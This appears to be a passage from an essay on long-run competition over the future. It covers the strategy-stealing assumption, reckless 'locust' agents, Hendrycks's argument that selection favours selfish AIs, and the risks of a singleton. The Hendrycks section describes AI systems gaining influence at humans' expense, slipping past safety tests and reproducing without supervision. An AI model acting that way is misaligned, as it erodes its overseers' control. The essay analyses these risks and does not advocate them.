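Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose because they spend early, but they could choose to wait. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the more general idea that whatever strategy an AI with bad goals might use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. This influence is "flexible", meaning the group can decide later what to do with it. If this is right, people who control 99% of the world's resources today can expect to keep roughly 99% of the influence over the future.

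The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Competition over the future is not a game of this kind, and Christiano describes the idea as an assumption made for the sake of argument.

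In the example of the two groups, the eudaemonic group could invest everything for 500 years and then have half of all the wealth to enjoy. It could also give up 0.1 percentage points of growth during that time and still finish with 38%. This makes Bostrom's argument much less threatening, because good values need not slow a group's growth until the contest is over.

But the contest has to end at some point, or the time to spend the resources never comes. In space it might end when every galaxy within reach has an owner, if owners can easily defend what they have. Some people think they could, because an attacker would have to carry weapons across enormous distances to fight someone with the resources of a whole galaxy. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident these people are. If attacking is easier than defending, good agents will have to keep arming themselves indefinitely, because a locust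 that enjoys building weapons will never agree to stop.

Copying a strategy also requires understanding it, and Wei Dai objected in the discussion of Christiano's post that people may be unable even to recognise a subtle one. He also argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will respect the owner's mistakes, and so may lose to an AI without an owner. Christiano replied that the owner need not give detailed orders. A person could ask an AI to make money while keeping them in control of it, and let the AI judge which resources were worth having. Wei Dai thought this reply relied on a vague idea of what the owner wants. He thought Christiano defined it narrowly when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

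They agree more about what people will actually do. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. His assumption is about the strategies open to a well-advised group, so it could be true even if most people never use those strategies.

### Winning by not stopping to think

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and his main example is locusts. If locusts can reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning this one, good agents can match their speed only by burning the resources they were trying to save.

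How much a small advantage in speed matters depends on where the two sides start. A star 1,000 light-years from Earth is 2,000 years away at half the speed of light. Locusts from Earth who travel 1% faster would arrive about 20 years earlier, and they would reach every other star first as well. If the locusts came from a distant galaxy and set out at the same time, the two sides would meet almost exactly halfway between their homes, so the extra speed would gain the locusts almost nothing. Locusts of our own making would therefore be more dangerous than locusts from a distant galaxy.

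Good agents may have other disadvantages. Some will not lie or break promises, and some have to protect fragile human bodies. If the most effective strategy involves a great deal of suffering, an agent that cares about suffering cannot use it without defeating its own purpose.

Carlsmith also suggests that agents may win by being less reflective or cautious, even if they are making a mistake by their own standards. One society might spend a century working out what it values before it launches any probes, while another immediately launches probes at half the speed of light. By the time the first society launches, the second has a lead of 50 light-years. If the second society's members had stopped to think, they might have been horrified by what they were about to do. Unlike locusts, they have a reason to agree to wait, but they would have to reflect a little to see it, and their lead comes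 from not reflecting.

This argument is limited because Carlsmith can choose any imaginable rival. Finding some that would beat good agents does not show that such rivals will ever exist. He also doubts that a universe full of locusts would be completely worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if consciousness comes with that sort of intelligence, many of them would be conscious. Still, he thinks there is a serious enough chance that unlimited competition would end very badly that nobody should simply let it happen.

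### Wild animals or livestock?

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI development could produce rivals of this kind without anyone intending it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he notes that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. Developers try many versions, build new ones from the most successful, and drop those that nobody uses. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to weaken human control over this process. He also argues that natural selection generally favours selfishness towards other species.

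An AI can be selfish in this sense without having a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. If an AI helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, it counts as selfish because people lose some control, even if the engineers are delighted with its work.

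Animals often help their relatives, or others who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that AIs would help people much for either reason, because an AI's closest relatives are other AIs, and humans may eventually have little to offer in return.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* that this overlooks who does the selecting. Wild animals leave offspring if they survive and breed, but farmers choose which of their sheep will breed, and for thousands of years they have preferred docile ones. Boudry and Friederich think AI is much closer to livestock, because developers can look ahead, select for obedience, and withdraw a system that misbehaves. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI if customers want obedient systems. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they began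 to reproduce without human supervision.

Their reply is a convincing argument against the claim that AI systems must become selfish merely because they evolve. It is less reassuring about traits that breeders cannot see or have no reason to avoid. Breeders have produced chickens that grow too fast for their legs to support them, because buyers want cheap meat and the harm falls on the chickens.

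Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an AI system, 100 of which tend to gain influence at people's expense. A safety test removes 90 of these, leaving 10 among the remaining 910 versions. If the tendency makes a version ten times as likely to become a bestseller, about 10% of bestsellers will have it, the same as its share of all versions before the test. A test that caught 99 of the 100 would reduce this to about 1%. Domesticating AI systems can therefore work, but only if developers' tests reduce a harmful trait more than market competition increases it.

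### When cultures stop dying out

Hanson has more recently worried about too little selection. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures constantly change their norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms work. For most of history the world had many small cultures, and those whose norms served them badly lost wars, starved or shrank. Today most people belong to a few very large cultures that increasingly resemble one another, and peace and wealth help these cultures survive even when their norms serve them badly. Firms still have many rivals and often go bankrupt, so Hanson thinks that company cultures keep working much better than national ones.

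Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations the population is less than 2% of its original size. Hanson expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to replace the shrinking cultures. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if their numbers doubled every 25 years, there would be 1.6 billion after three centuries.

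The Amish complicate the claim that competition favours the reckless. They adopt new technology slowly, after considering how it would affect their communities, yet their population is growing much faster than their neighbours'. But they are also pacifists living inside a powerful state that protects them from conquest, protection that the Moriori lacked. Their caution can spread through births because their neighbours cannot take their farms.

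Falling birth rates may not show that a culture is going wrong. People may have fewer children because housing and education have become expensive, which governments could change. Cultures can also correct mistakes by copying each other, and people can move to better-run places, so a society may learn from failure without dying out. Hanson's argument is stronger where the damage appears slowly and every large culture has adopted the same norm, because then no culture is an obvious success to copy. Waiting for other groups to replace the failing ones would be a slow remedy, as it was even in New Guinea.

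### The dangers of stopping competition

If Hanson is right about culture, Bostrom's remedy could make the problem worse. A singleton might have only one culture, and no rival would replace it if its norms began to fail. A singleton would also be harder to remove or escape than any past tyranny, because there would be no other states. Coalitions of states defeated Napoleon and Hitler, and people have often escaped bad governments by moving abroad.

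Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned, though he takes the dangers of control seriously. Somebody would have to forbid people to create such agents, or limit how fast anyone could colonise space, reproduce or build weapons. This would take great foresight. The result might be totalitarian or merely incompetent, and it might end experiment and discovery.

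Whether the risk is worth taking depends on guesses that nobody can make with confidence. Suppose that unlimited competition would preserve 20% of the future's potential value, a good singleton would preserve 90%, and a bad one would preserve nothing. Creating a singleton is then the better choice if the chance of a good one is above 22%. But a tyranny that filled the galaxy with suffering would be much worse than nothing. If the harm it did were as great as the value a good singleton would preserve, the chance would have to be above 61%. If competition would also preserve 60% of the value instead of 20%, the chance would have to be above 83%.

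A singleton could reduce some of these dangers with only a few rules. It could ban conquest and unlicensed space probes while letting societies differ, trade and attract each other's members, much as fishing regulators set the total catch and leave crews to compete over costs and prices. That would preserve much of the variety Hanson wants, and people could still leave a badly run society for a better one.

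Such a power might not stay so limited. A singleton removes competition between independent powers, but people would still compete to control it. As in the great powers, selection among leaders may favour those who will do whatever keeps them in office, and in a singleton no foreign rival would punish their mistakes. Bostrom's remedy therefore needs institutions that ensure ruthlessness goes unrewarded inside the government as well as outside it. A singleton that restrained its own growth could also lose to aliens who had not restrained theirs, although Carlsmith suspects life is so rare that we may never meet any.

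A less drastic step would be an agreement among the powers on Earth to launch no interstellar probes for a century or two. It would need inspectors and a credible threat against anyone who cheated, but it would not require a world government. The delay would be very short compared with the time it takes to cross a galaxy, and it would give people time to think about what they wanted before the fastest of them left.
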